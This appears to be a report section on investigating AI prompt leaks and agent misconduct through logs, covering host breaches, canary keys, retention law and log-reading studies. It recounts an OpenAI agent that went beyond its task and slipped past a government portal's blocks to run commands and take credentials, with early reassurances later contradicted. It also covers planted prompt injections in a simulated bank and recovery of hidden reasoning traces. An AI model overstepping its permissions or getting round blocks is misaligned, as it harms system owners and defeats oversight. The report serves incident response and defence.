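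All three companies published explanations, which ENTER.CO summarises. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a password on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that an outsider had used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that was processing requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita said it had wrongly sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

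These are probably not the same three hosts that Dragos considered compromised, since Novita described a routing mistake rather than a break-in. Phala's dates overlap with the theft of the 200 keys, but that alone does not show that the keys came from Phala.

Novita's mistake also helps explain why a privacy setting can fail. Moore's summary was that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". In an earlier version of OpenRouter's *Providers*, a public list of hosts, Novita had a zero-retention label and MiniMax did not. A customer could have chosen Novita for its label and still had prompts end up with MiniMax, which had made no such promise to OpenRouter's customers.

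A host that keeps its promise can still leak prompts while it processes them. NEAR AI, another provider, offers a confidential mode in which special hardware prevents even the server's operator from reading requests. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in the software running inside the area protected by that hardware. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker could have read requests, including confidential ones, while the server processed them.

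### What a used canary proves

When someone uses a canary, it is strong evidence that the prompt containing it leaked, because a long random key is almost impossible to guess. To find out which company on the route was at fault, an investigator has to compare routes. If the same router sends canaries to ten hosts and thieves use only those sent to one of them, the fault is probably at that host or somewhere beyond it. The comparison also helps rule out a theft from Dragos, since thieves with the researchers' own list could have used canaries from every route.

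An unused canary proves much less. Moore's 200 stolen keys are about one for every ten thousand prompts, but this is not an estimate of how often prompts leak, because only some of the prompts went through the compromised host and a thief can copy a key without trying it. If thieves try a random 5% of the keys they steal, there is a 36% chance that they try none of 20 stolen canaries, and a 0.6% chance that they try none of 100. A company that plants a single fake key therefore can't conclude much if nobody uses it, and even a thousand fake keys wouldn't detect a thief who wants business plans and ignores keys.

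Many canaries also depend on contacting their owner over the internet. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that these fail when the thief works offline or a service strips out the part that makes the contact. They propose hiding an identifier in a document's text, which AI services would check for before passing the document to a model. This would need no contact with the owner, but it would work only with services that agreed to check.

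A fake key in the factory memo would help show that someone had copied the memo. It would identify the session only if each session received a different key, much as a company can give each reader a distinct copy of a document.

### Hidden reasoning in published session logs

Developers who post logs of their AI sessions online often include the model's reasoning in encrypted form, sometimes without knowing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of this text from users, but they send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block. The software returns the block with the next request, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

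Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that outsiders could read these blocks. They collected 315,320 blocks from public repositories and recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, or about one item for every 570 blocks. Of these, 62 API keys (which software uses to identify itself to a service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from sessions with real users. Reading the blocks took deliberate effort, but nobody had manipulated the model in the original sessions.

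Some developers had tried to remove private details before publishing, but they could not read some of the text and so could not check it. In other cases, the model's reasoning mentioned details that the user had never typed and that the model had received from its memory of earlier conversations.

The researchers had no originals to compare with the recovered text. In controlled tests, its length closely matched the length the providers reported, so most of the text is probably accurate, though an individual password could still contain an error.

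The researchers told the providers about the flaw, and Willison later wrote that it appeared to be fixed. A fix can't protect secrets that people have already read, so developers who published such logs should replace any password or key the model might have seen, including those they removed from the visible text.

An investigator could easily overlook this kind of leak. A search of the company's published files for the leaked words would find nothing, because the words are inside an encrypted block. The company's own prompt-and-response log may contain the same blocks, and the company can't search the text inside them.

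### Matching the leaked text to its source

Two other explanations involve the user's own browser or account. SC Media describes free browser add-ons, such as ad blockers, that can copy everything a user and a chatbot write to each other. The researcher Lee Dryburgh searched a commercial database of such conversations and retrieved about 490 different prompts from at least 435 people. Users may also publish a conversation by creating a share link. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* reports that another researcher collected 143,000 public conversations, some of which contained keys.

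The leaked text can help an investigator choose between these explanations, because each source has access to different parts of a session.

| Possible source | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Router, reseller or host | The whole request, including retrieved documents, and usually the answer |
| Stored prompt-and-response log | Whatever the log kept |
| Browser add-on | What the user typed and the answer on the screen |
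| Shared conversation | The parts that the chatbot makes visible through the link |
| Published session log | Prompts, answers and tool results, and possibly hidden reasoning |

Suppose the leaked text includes a passage of the memo that the assistant retrieved but never repeated in an answer. A browser add-on that copies only the conversation could not have obtained that passage from the session, but the model's host could have. If the leak contains only the answer, the investigator can't rule out any source in the table, or an employee who copied the answer by hand.

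If the leaked text comes from sessions by many employees, all on the same two days in October and all sent to the same host, a break-in at the host is more likely than a series of separate jailbreaks. The company can see this pattern only if it has a record of which host handled each request, and a router's customer may have to get that information from the router.

### Logging the text or only the details around it

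These comparisons are much easier if the company has kept the full text of its prompts and answers, but then the text can also leak from those logs. The company can instead keep only metadata, such as the user, time, model, host and length of each request.

Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes attackers who stole cloud credentials from several AWS customers and used them to run AI models. AWS did not log prompts and answers by default, and none of the victims had turned logging on, so investigators at the security firm Permiso could not tell what the attackers were doing. Permiso then deliberately leaked one of its own keys with full logging turned on. Over two days it recorded more than 75,000 successful requests. Metadata would have revealed this heavy use, but Permiso needed the text of the prompts and answers to see that almost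 all the requests came from a sexual role-play service.

Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that Vyro AI, which makes several chatbot and image apps, left 116 gigabytes of logs on a server that anyone could open. The logs contained users' prompts, as well as login tokens that a thief could have used to take over accounts and read older conversations. When Cybernews found the server on 22 April, it had been visible since mid-February. It held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but a thief who kept returning could have copied about two months' worth.

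Stolen metadata exposes less than stolen prompts or credentials. In November 2025 an attacker copied data about some of OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed use of OpenAI's website. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations but no prompts, passwords or API keys. Customers had to watch for fraudulent messages but did not have to replace their credentials.

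Metadata can also be incomplete. llm-d's *end to end and fine grained tracing in llm d* describes monitoring for software that runs language models. The monitoring records the length, timing and routing of requests but never their text, and by default it samples only 10% of them. That is enough to find out why a service is slow, but an investigator looking for one leaked session would have a 90% chance of finding no record of it.

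Providers differ on whether to keep prompts and answers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system that looks for misuse automatically and sends the company only a limited warning, so that eligible customers can keep zero retention. Anthropic decided to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. According to Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, Anthropic expected this to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. A customer with zero retention can't rely on the provider to have the text after a leak, so it has to decide beforehand whether to keep its own copy.

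### Making stored text less dangerous

A company that does keep the text can reduce the risk in several ways, most of which make an investigation harder.

| Method | What a thief of the log gets | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: removing secrets before storage | Everything the software failed to recognise | The exact secret that leaked |
| Fingerprints: storing short values computed from the text | No readable text, though short secrets may be guessable | Paraphrases and anything else that changed |
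| Encryption, with the keys stored elsewhere | Unreadable text, unless the thief also gets the keys | The ability to search all sessions quickly |
| Recording who opens the log | Everything, if nothing else protects it | Nothing |

Redaction works best on secrets with a standard format, such as AWS keys. Network Security Magazine warns that it misses sensitive text that doesn't look like a key, so it could miss the factory memo, which is in ordinary English. Redaction is still worth doing, especially before a prompt leaves the company, because a host can't leak a key it never received. In the log, the software should replace each key with a different label so that the investigator can tell which one to cancel.

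Fingerprints are more useful for the memo if the company computes one for each sentence instead of one for each answer, because the investigator can then match individual leaked sentences, though not summaries.

Encryption preserves the most evidence. If each session has its own key, the investigator can use the access log to identify the twelve sessions that read the memo and unlock only those, leaving everyone else's conversations private. A complete access log then matters even more, because nobody would think to unlock a thirteenth session that was missing from it. Encryption also doesn't protect text that an attacker copies while the server is still processing it, as could have happened at NEAR AI.

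A record of who opened the log is mainly useful against insiders, who may have permission to read the log but no good reason to open a particular conversation. It does not stop anyone from reading the log. The company should store the record where those insiders can't change it. The record needs to contain only who opened which entry, when and why, because if it also copied the text, the memo could leak from it too.

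## The Medicare portal intrusion and how long records must last

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent researching medicine spending went beyond its task, got into non-public parts of an Australian government website and took data from its server. Nobody had jailbroken the agent, and it did not leak its context window. The case matters for access logs because OpenAI discovered the intrusion weeks later in its stored records of its agents' actions, while the agency that ran the website had not noticed it.

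### From the intrusion to the tabled documents

The agency Services Australia runs the website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which gives researchers totals from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reprints much of a later statement in which OpenAI said it had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it took actions OpenAI had not authorised.

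Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and text messages. They are in eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got into the portal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion after reviewing past agent runs |
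| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the intrusion public |
| 23 November | The government tables almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament |

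OpenAI therefore waited about four weeks after documenting the intrusion before it told the agency. It said it wanted to investigate first and give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the delay had been a mistake and that it was better to share partial information early.

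On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June, including non-public historical bushfire data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, counts this as the sixth Australian government site that OpenAI had notified. By the inquiry's hearing on 6 October, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

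### What each side's records could show

OpenAI has described its run records but not published them. It stated the agent's task, explained how the agent got in, and listed what the agent read and wrote, so the records must include the task, the agent's tool calls and at least some of the results. Services Australia has said less about the portal's server logs, so the right-hand column below describes what an ordinary web server usually records: the time, the sender's network address, the page requested, whether the request succeeded and the size of the reply.

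| Question | OpenAI's run records | The portal's server logs |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent trying to do? | The task and the steps it took | Nothing |
| What did it send? | Its requests as it wrote them | The page requested, but often not text sent in the body of the request |
| What did it receive? | Whatever the tool returned to the model | Usually only the size of each reply |
| Did it change anything on the server? | What the agent tried to change and any result it saw | Little, unless the server also logged changes to files |
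| Had anyone else used the same weakness? | Nothing | Possibly, if the logs go back far enough |

Neither set of records is enough on its own. OpenAI's records explain the agent's behaviour, but OpenAI has an interest in making the incident look small. Investigators could check its account against the server logs if they knew where to look. A list of exact times from OpenAI would let Services Australia examine about an hour of traffic instead of three months. OpenAI's email offered "supporting evidence", and the company told ITPro that it was giving the affected organisations technical information (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

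Only Services Australia could answer the table's last question, because OpenAI's records would not show an intruder unconnected with OpenAI. If a person had found the same weakness in May, even a perfect review by OpenAI could miss it.

A server log can also point to the wrong sender. OpenAI says its agents used outside browsing and download services to collect statistics from sources including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute's logs for those requests would probably show the services' addresses, not OpenAI's.

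However, such services can keep useful records of their own. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes how the non-profit research lab Transluce used public records from urlquery.net to trace agents that probed the institute and two American sites in May and June. Transluce linked them to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. Transluce found the activity without either side's logs, but this method can only find requests that passed through a service with public records.

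### Why the agency did not notice

Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the intrusion, Cyprus Mail reported. No detailed explanation is public yet, but the way the portal worked suggests some reasons. Anyone could use it, so there was no stolen account to raise an alarm. OpenAI said in its email that the agent sent its instructions through the public reporting interface, which also receives ordinary requests for statistics. OpenAI also said it had found no sign that the agent deleted data or set up lasting access, either of which might have drawn attention.

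The portal refused requests from the agent, and Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks. Public websites refuse automated visitors all the time, so a burst of refused requests at four in the morning might look suspicious only in hindsight. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

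The server may still have logged every request without anyone having a reason to look at the logs. Similarly, OpenAI had the run records from the start but for several weeks did not connect them with an intrusion. It made the connection when the attack on Hugging Face in July, also by its agents, led it to review past runs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for an urgent review. That would cut the delay from weeks to perhaps hours, but the company has not published a test that outsiders could check.

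### What "no evidence" was worth

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia, as both IT-Online and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) report. OpenAI mentioned one small test file that the model had written to the server in the email, but referred to "files" in the statement.

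OpenAI may have found the credentials after sending the email, or it may have changed its mind about what counted as a credential. Either way, someone at Services Australia who relied on the email might have left passwords unchanged for over two weeks.

The government's early assurances also proved too broad. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' visits to three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age. Days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that a New South Wales crime-statistics tool had returned configuration details and operational logs. OpenAI called the Victorian case unclear because it depended on what the agency meant to make public.

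A review may find no evidence of access because complete records show none, because the records omit the relevant detail, as with the files missing from Copilot's audit log, or because the reviewers have not reached the relevant records. The last explanation seems to fit the New South Wales case, since the records existed in June and OpenAI found the access in late September. At the same inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". How reliable that finding is depends on which runs Anthropic had recorded and how it searched them.

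The claim that the agent saw no patient records is better supported, because it does not depend on the logs. Marles said the portal held only aggregated data, with no individual claims or medical histories, and Australian officials said it was separate from the systems that process claims.

This argument is weaker if any of the credentials opened other systems, because the evidence of their use would then be in those systems' logs, possibly dated well after June. OpenAI has not said publicly what the credentials opened. Albanese said on 23 September, New York time, that the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the network, but that was five days before OpenAI's public statement mentioned credentials.

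### Whether the agent needed to hack anything

Martin, writing for the news site The Record, questioned whether the agent had broken in. Archived copies of the portal's code showed that an upgrade in March 2025 had added a login page but also enabled guest access, which signed visitors in automatically without a password. The code routed anyone using the statistics service through guest access.

The archive also suggested innocent explanations for some of what Albanese had described. The same published code listed the server's internal folders, so the agent could have learned internal file names by reading it. The files it supposedly wrote to the server could have been chart images, because the portal had been saving a temporary image for every chart request since at least 2018.

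These are good reasons to doubt the government's first description, which did not say how the agent got in. They are much weaker reasons to doubt OpenAI's account. OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, then created a test file and read it back. In its public statement, it added that the model ran commands and looked at source code. Following a site's directions to guest access involves none of these actions. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate what its agent had done, and Services Australia's staff confirmed that there was a vulnerability.

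Both accounts may be partly right. The agent could have come in through the guest entrance, which needed no password, and exploited the vulnerability once it was inside. Kwon told the inquiry that the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated", which is consistent with a badly secured site.

The full text of the agent's requests would probably settle the question by showing whether they contained commands for the server or only asked for charts. Martin reported on 25 September that neither side had released its logs of the agent's activity, and there is no sign that either has since. The documents tabled in November were correspondence, so the public still has to judge the case from descriptions of the evidence.

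### How long the logs had to last

OpenAI's email came just under 83 days after the intrusion. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84, but the first is an American date and the second an Australian one. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the intrusion and another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took five more to confirm the vulnerability. The server logs from 19 June therefore had to last at least 88 days to be of any use to investigators.

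If the portal had deleted its logs after 30 days, the relevant entries would have disappeared on 19 July, before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. With a 90-day limit, they would have lasted until 17 September, two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability. An organisation that receives such a warning should therefore suspend automatic deletion before checking whether the warning is genuine.

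For comparison, Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, though this depends on the customer's licence and settings. A record made on 19 June would have lasted until 16 December, which is long enough for the Medicare case because the vulnerability was confirmed about three months earlier.

Keeping logs for 180 days is not long enough to cover everything OpenAI might still find. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025. On the day of the October hearing, an organisation with 180 days of logs could look back only to 9 April. If OpenAI had told the organisation that day about an intrusion in January, only OpenAI would have had records of it, and the organisation could not have checked OpenAI's account or found out whether anyone else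 had got in.

How long logs must be kept also depends on the age of the weakness. Nobody has publicly established that the Medicare vulnerability dates from the March 2025 upgrade. If it does, 180 days of logs in mid-September 2026 would have covered only the last third of the time it was open, and even a year of logs would have missed the first six months.

This case suggests that 90 days is too short for any system that outsiders can reach, though one case can't establish the right period for everyone. A year is a more reasonable minimum for basic access records, which take up little space. At a kilobyte each, a million records a day would come to about 365 gigabytes a year.

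Full records of what agents did are far larger. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than US$500,000 a day. The company searches the records with its own AI models, which run on around 7,000 specialised processors. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, the models look for signs such as unauthorised access or changes to websites and the use of passwords or other credentials. Few organisations could afford such a search, so most would do better to keep smaller records that they can search quickly.

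### What the law requires

Several laws require organisations to keep or use logs, but none of the rules below guarantees that a record of a particular access will exist when an investigator needs it.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires | Period for keeping logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Systems that can record events automatically | None, but the system must be able to log throughout its lifetime |
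| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The same providers | Keeping the logs they control | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations that use those systems | Keeping the logs they control | At least six months |
| HIPAA Security Rule, section 164.312(b) | US health insurers, most health providers and contractors that handle their data | Ways to "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information | None stated |
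| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data | Reporting most breaches to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible | None stated |
| GDPR, Article 5 | The same organisations | Collecting only the personal data they need | No longer than necessary |

The three AI Act duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. An AI office assistant that answers questions about a factory closure would normally fall into neither group, so these articles would not require its operator to keep logs.

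A developer in OpenAI's position probably would not either, even if the target had been European. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI was running an internal model that it did not intend to release.

Where Article 12 applies, it requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. It lists specific fields that the log must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, so a hiring system could comply without recording every document it read. Articles 19 and 26(6) also cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a customer whose agent runs on a provider's servers may have few logs to keep. Their six-month minimum is subject to other laws, particularly those on data protection.

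HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity, and Section 164.308 requires them to review audit logs regularly. HIPAA does not apply to an Australian agency, but these rules are meant to prevent what may have happened in the Medicare case, where a server logged the requests and no one examined them.

HIPAA sets no specific retention period for logs. The six-year period in section 164.316 applies to written policies and to records of actions that organisations must document under the rule. Many organisations also keep their audit logs for six years to be safe, but the text doesn't clearly require this for every log entry, so another organisation could reasonably choose a shorter period.

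### Reporting breaches while keeping less data

Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires an organisation reporting a breach to tell the regulator roughly how many people and records it affected, where possible. Good logs are valuable here because the organisation can't describe the breach well without knowing what the intruder read. It must also document every personal-data breach, including those it doesn't have to report. But the 72-hour deadline for reporting starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so if it never examines its logs, the deadline may not start for months.

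Article 33 also lets an organisation report what it knows and send the rest in stages, which addresses OpenAI's reason for waiting. But it would not have required OpenAI to email Services Australia, even if European personal data had been involved, because an outsider that breaks in has no duty under the article to tell the victim. The organisation responsible for the data must tell the regulator, and its contractors must tell that organisation. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which could close this gap, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it.

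Article 5 of the GDPR limits what an organisation may keep for investigating leaks. An access log is personal data, since it shows which employee looked at what, and prompts can contain far more sensitive details. Under the GDPR's introductory text, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is "strictly necessary and proportionate". A company would struggle to justify keeping every prompt for ten years in case of an investigation, or deleting its access records after a week and then being unable to tell the regulator what leaked.

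A company could sensibly satisfy both articles by keeping different records for different periods. It could keep basic access records for a year or more and the full text of prompts and answers for 90 days, and suspend deletion once someone reports a possible leak. If the warning came late, the text might already be gone. That would be a real loss, because a record with only times and destinations could not have shown that the Medicare agent retrieved credentials.

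OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare intrusion because it owned the agent and had kept records of the runs. If the agent had belonged to a customer with zero data retention, the customer would have had to reconstruct the intrusion from its own records. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes automated misuse checks in which such a customer receives the full alerts and controls the encrypted storage.

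## Experiments in reconstructing an agent's actions from its logs

OpenAI is using AI models to search its agents' records because there are far too many records for people to read. Smaller organisations have the same problem, since one agent can take thousands of actions in a few days. A model can turn those actions into a readable account within minutes, but an investigator then has to know which statements in it the records support.

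### Three questions about a payment

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents that handled payments and files in a simulated bank. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers had asked the agents to write a short explanation before each tool call and to list the inputs they were relying on by labels such as "in-3".

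The researchers started with 96 runs. Half had no attack, and in the other half they tried to plant an instruction in a document or a transaction description. They used a fixed rule to pick one action from each run and one value in that action, such as an account number or a date. Thirty-two runs had nothing suitable to pick, which left 64 cases.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the evidence for each case and answered three questions:

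1. Did the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which documents or tool results from before the action contained it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

After a fraudulent payment, the first two answers help show who supplied the account number. If the number was in the user's request, the user chose the destination, but if it appeared only in a document the agent had read, someone else may have.

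The answer to the third question is the set of earlier records that contain the value and that the agent cited. If H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the set of labels the agent cited, and m(b) is the record that label b refers to, the answer is H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}. Finding these records requires m, which in practice is a table of bindings that links each label to a record.

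### What "in-3" refers to

In the paper's worked example, the agent opened a file containing a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3". The researchers gave each reader two versions of the evidence. Both included the log of tool calls and the agent's explanation but left out the user's request. Only one included a binding table, which showed that "in-3" was the result of opening the bill.

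| Question | Justified answer without the table | Justified answer with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Was the account number in the user's request? | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| Which earlier records contained it? | The bill | The bill |
| Which of those did the agent cite? | Insufficient evidence | The bill |

The bank's confirmation of the transfer also contained the account number, but it arrived after the agent had acted, so it could not have been the source.

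In both versions, Sonnet correctly answered that the agent had cited the bill, but only the version with the table let anyone check the answer. Without the table, Sonnet was making a sensible guess, since the bill was the only earlier record in the log with that account number. However, "in-3" could have been the user's request or some other document, so an investigator who put Sonnet's answer in a report would be asserting a link that nobody had confirmed.

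Yun and colleagues therefore scored each answer twice, once against the complete record and once against what the supplied evidence justified. On the second measure, a reader scored a point for correctly saying that the evidence was insufficient.

### Correct guesses

The third question could not be answered without the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, the agent had given no list of citations, or the answer was "none" whatever the labels meant. These are the results for the 28:

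| Reader | Binding table | Supported answers | Correctly said "insufficient evidence" | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the same test without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to then name the cited record when it had no way of knowing which one that was. In nine cases, Luna also claimed to know whether the value was in the user's request, even though it had not received the request.

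Guesses that are right 22 times out of 26 are useful as leads. But only 12 of Luna's 21 guesses were right, and an investigator on a real case has no complete record with which to tell which rate applies or which guesses are wrong. In four of the 28 cases, the agent had cited none of the records that contained the value, so naming the obvious record would have been a mistake.

An attacker might also plant instructions that shift the blame to an innocent document, so that the obvious record is the wrong one. The earlier experiment that produced the saved runs included 214 runs meant to test this, but the planted text never reached the agent in any of them. It is therefore unknown how the readers would cope with deliberately misleading records.

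In 11 cases without the table, Luna and Sonnet made the same correct but unsupported guess, so asking a second model would not have exposed that the models were guessing.

### The effect of adding bindings

Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of justified answers to the third question from 38 to 49 for Luna and from 26 to 49 for Sonnet. The number of answers that matched the complete record rose less, from 43 to 49 for Luna and from 46 to 49 for Sonnet, so much of the benefit came from making already correct answers checkable.

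When Yun and colleagues gave each of the 13 banking tasks equal weight, the gain in justified answers was about 14 percentage points for Luna and 32 for Sonnet. The intervals are wide, from almost zero to 30 points for Luna and from 15 to 51 for Sonnet.

The researchers also replaced labels like "in-3" with random ones, which would change the results if the readers were guessing from the numbers. When the readers had no table, random labels cut Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26, so logs still need to record what the labels refer to.

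The agent's own explanation did not help the readers find where a value had come from. Luna found the full set of earlier records in 60 of the 64 cases with only the tool log, and in 55 with the explanation and citations added. Sonnet found it in 64 cases with only the log and 63 with the additions. The differences are too small to show that explanations do harm, but investigators should not assume that an agent's comments make its log easier to read.

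Even with the table, both readers got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. They sometimes said the evidence was insufficient when it wasn't, and sometimes added a record that didn't belong in the answer.

A short conventional program made no mistakes in any version of the test. It searched the earlier records for the exact value, looked up the agent's labels in the table, and reported insufficient evidence if it needed a table and had none. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had defined the right answers by the same kind of matching, but it does show that these questions could be answered without a language model. With the table, the program named a cited record in 24 of the 64 cases, reported that there was none in 22, and reported that the agent had left out its citations in 18.

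Because the program relies on exact matching, it would miss an account number retyped with spaces or a reworded sentence from the factory memo. The study is also small and artificial. Yun and colleagues removed the binding tables on purpose, so their results do not show how often real logs lack them, and no human investigators took part.

Even a complete table shows only what the agent said it relied on. The agent may have cited the bill but chosen the account for some other reason, and Yun and colleagues make no claim about what caused its choice.

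### Finding stolen files in system logs

The readers in the banking study knew which action to examine, but investigators often don't know this at the start. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the suspicious activity themselves in the logs of Windows and Linux computers. These logs record which files each program read or wrote and which network connections it opened. A company that runs an agent on its own machines could use them to see that the agent's software opened the factory memo and then contacted an outside address, but the logs would not show the prompt.

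The benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios. The researchers created 25 on virtual machines and took 26 from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Models had to judge whether an alert was a real attack, find how an attacker kept access to a machine, find how the attacker moved to other machines, or find stolen data.

The stolen-data task contained seven thefts, including an upload to cloud storage and a copy to a USB drive. A model had to name the stolen file and the time of the theft. It also received logs of ordinary work with no thefts. The logs were too long for some models' context windows, so the researchers split them into blocks. The table shows the combined results for both sets of scenarios, obtained with a condensed version of the logs.

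| Model | Thefts found, out of 7 | False alarms | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 37 | 16% |

Anand and colleagues measure false alarms as a share of log lines. This gives all of these models a rate of 0.1% or below, but it understates the work involved. An analyst using Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to check 44 reports to find seven thefts, in logs covering less than two hours of activity.

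All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But these models did better overall on the stolen-data task than on any other. In the DARPA scenarios, the best model found only 7 of 19 moves between machines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless blocks as attacks when judging alerts.

The results for stolen data also depended heavily on block size. With the standard 400 lines, both Gemini models found all five thefts in the researchers' own scenarios. With 200, 800 or 1,600 lines, they found two or three. Anand and colleagues describe performance as fairly stable across block sizes, which fits some of the other tasks but not this one. A company using such a tool could lose about half its detections by changing the block size.

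A more detailed prompt, which told models to ignore temporary and system files, raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 0.12 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of thefts found with the share of reports that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers had refined the prompt after looking at false alarms from some of the scenarios used to test it, so the improvement on unfamiliar logs might be smaller.

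### Why the models raised false alarms

Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms, across all the tasks, that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. One model called a task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence" of an attack, although the dataset's creators had labelled the activity harmless. In 17, the explanations also cited the order of events. Four of the 19 were debatable, for example because someone had switched off a system integrity check, which a security team might well want to know about.

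When the models were right, their explanations were mostly accurate. Another model scored the explanations for stolen data at about 4.2 out of 5 on average, and the researchers compared its ratings with their own on a sample of 30. Nobody scored the explanations for false alarms, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that an alert is correct.

Most false alarms, 350 in total, came from only one or two models, so Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models to filter them out. The log reviewers all had the relevant evidence, so a second reading could correct one model's odd interpretation of it. Agreement between readers was worth little in the banking study because the evidence was missing, and adding readers could not supply it.

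### Putting the steps in order

Finding one suspicious event is easier than reconstructing a whole attack. In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, to list an attacker's steps in order and cite the records for each. The best set-up got 39.6% of 849 steps right.

Smaller models often left relevant records they had found out of their accounts. Larger ones used more of what they found but put steps in the wrong order. Getting the order wrong would be a serious error in a leak investigation, because a request sent before an agent opened the factory memo can't have carried text the agent got by opening it. GPT-5.5 came across about 85% of the relevant records but cited only 62%.

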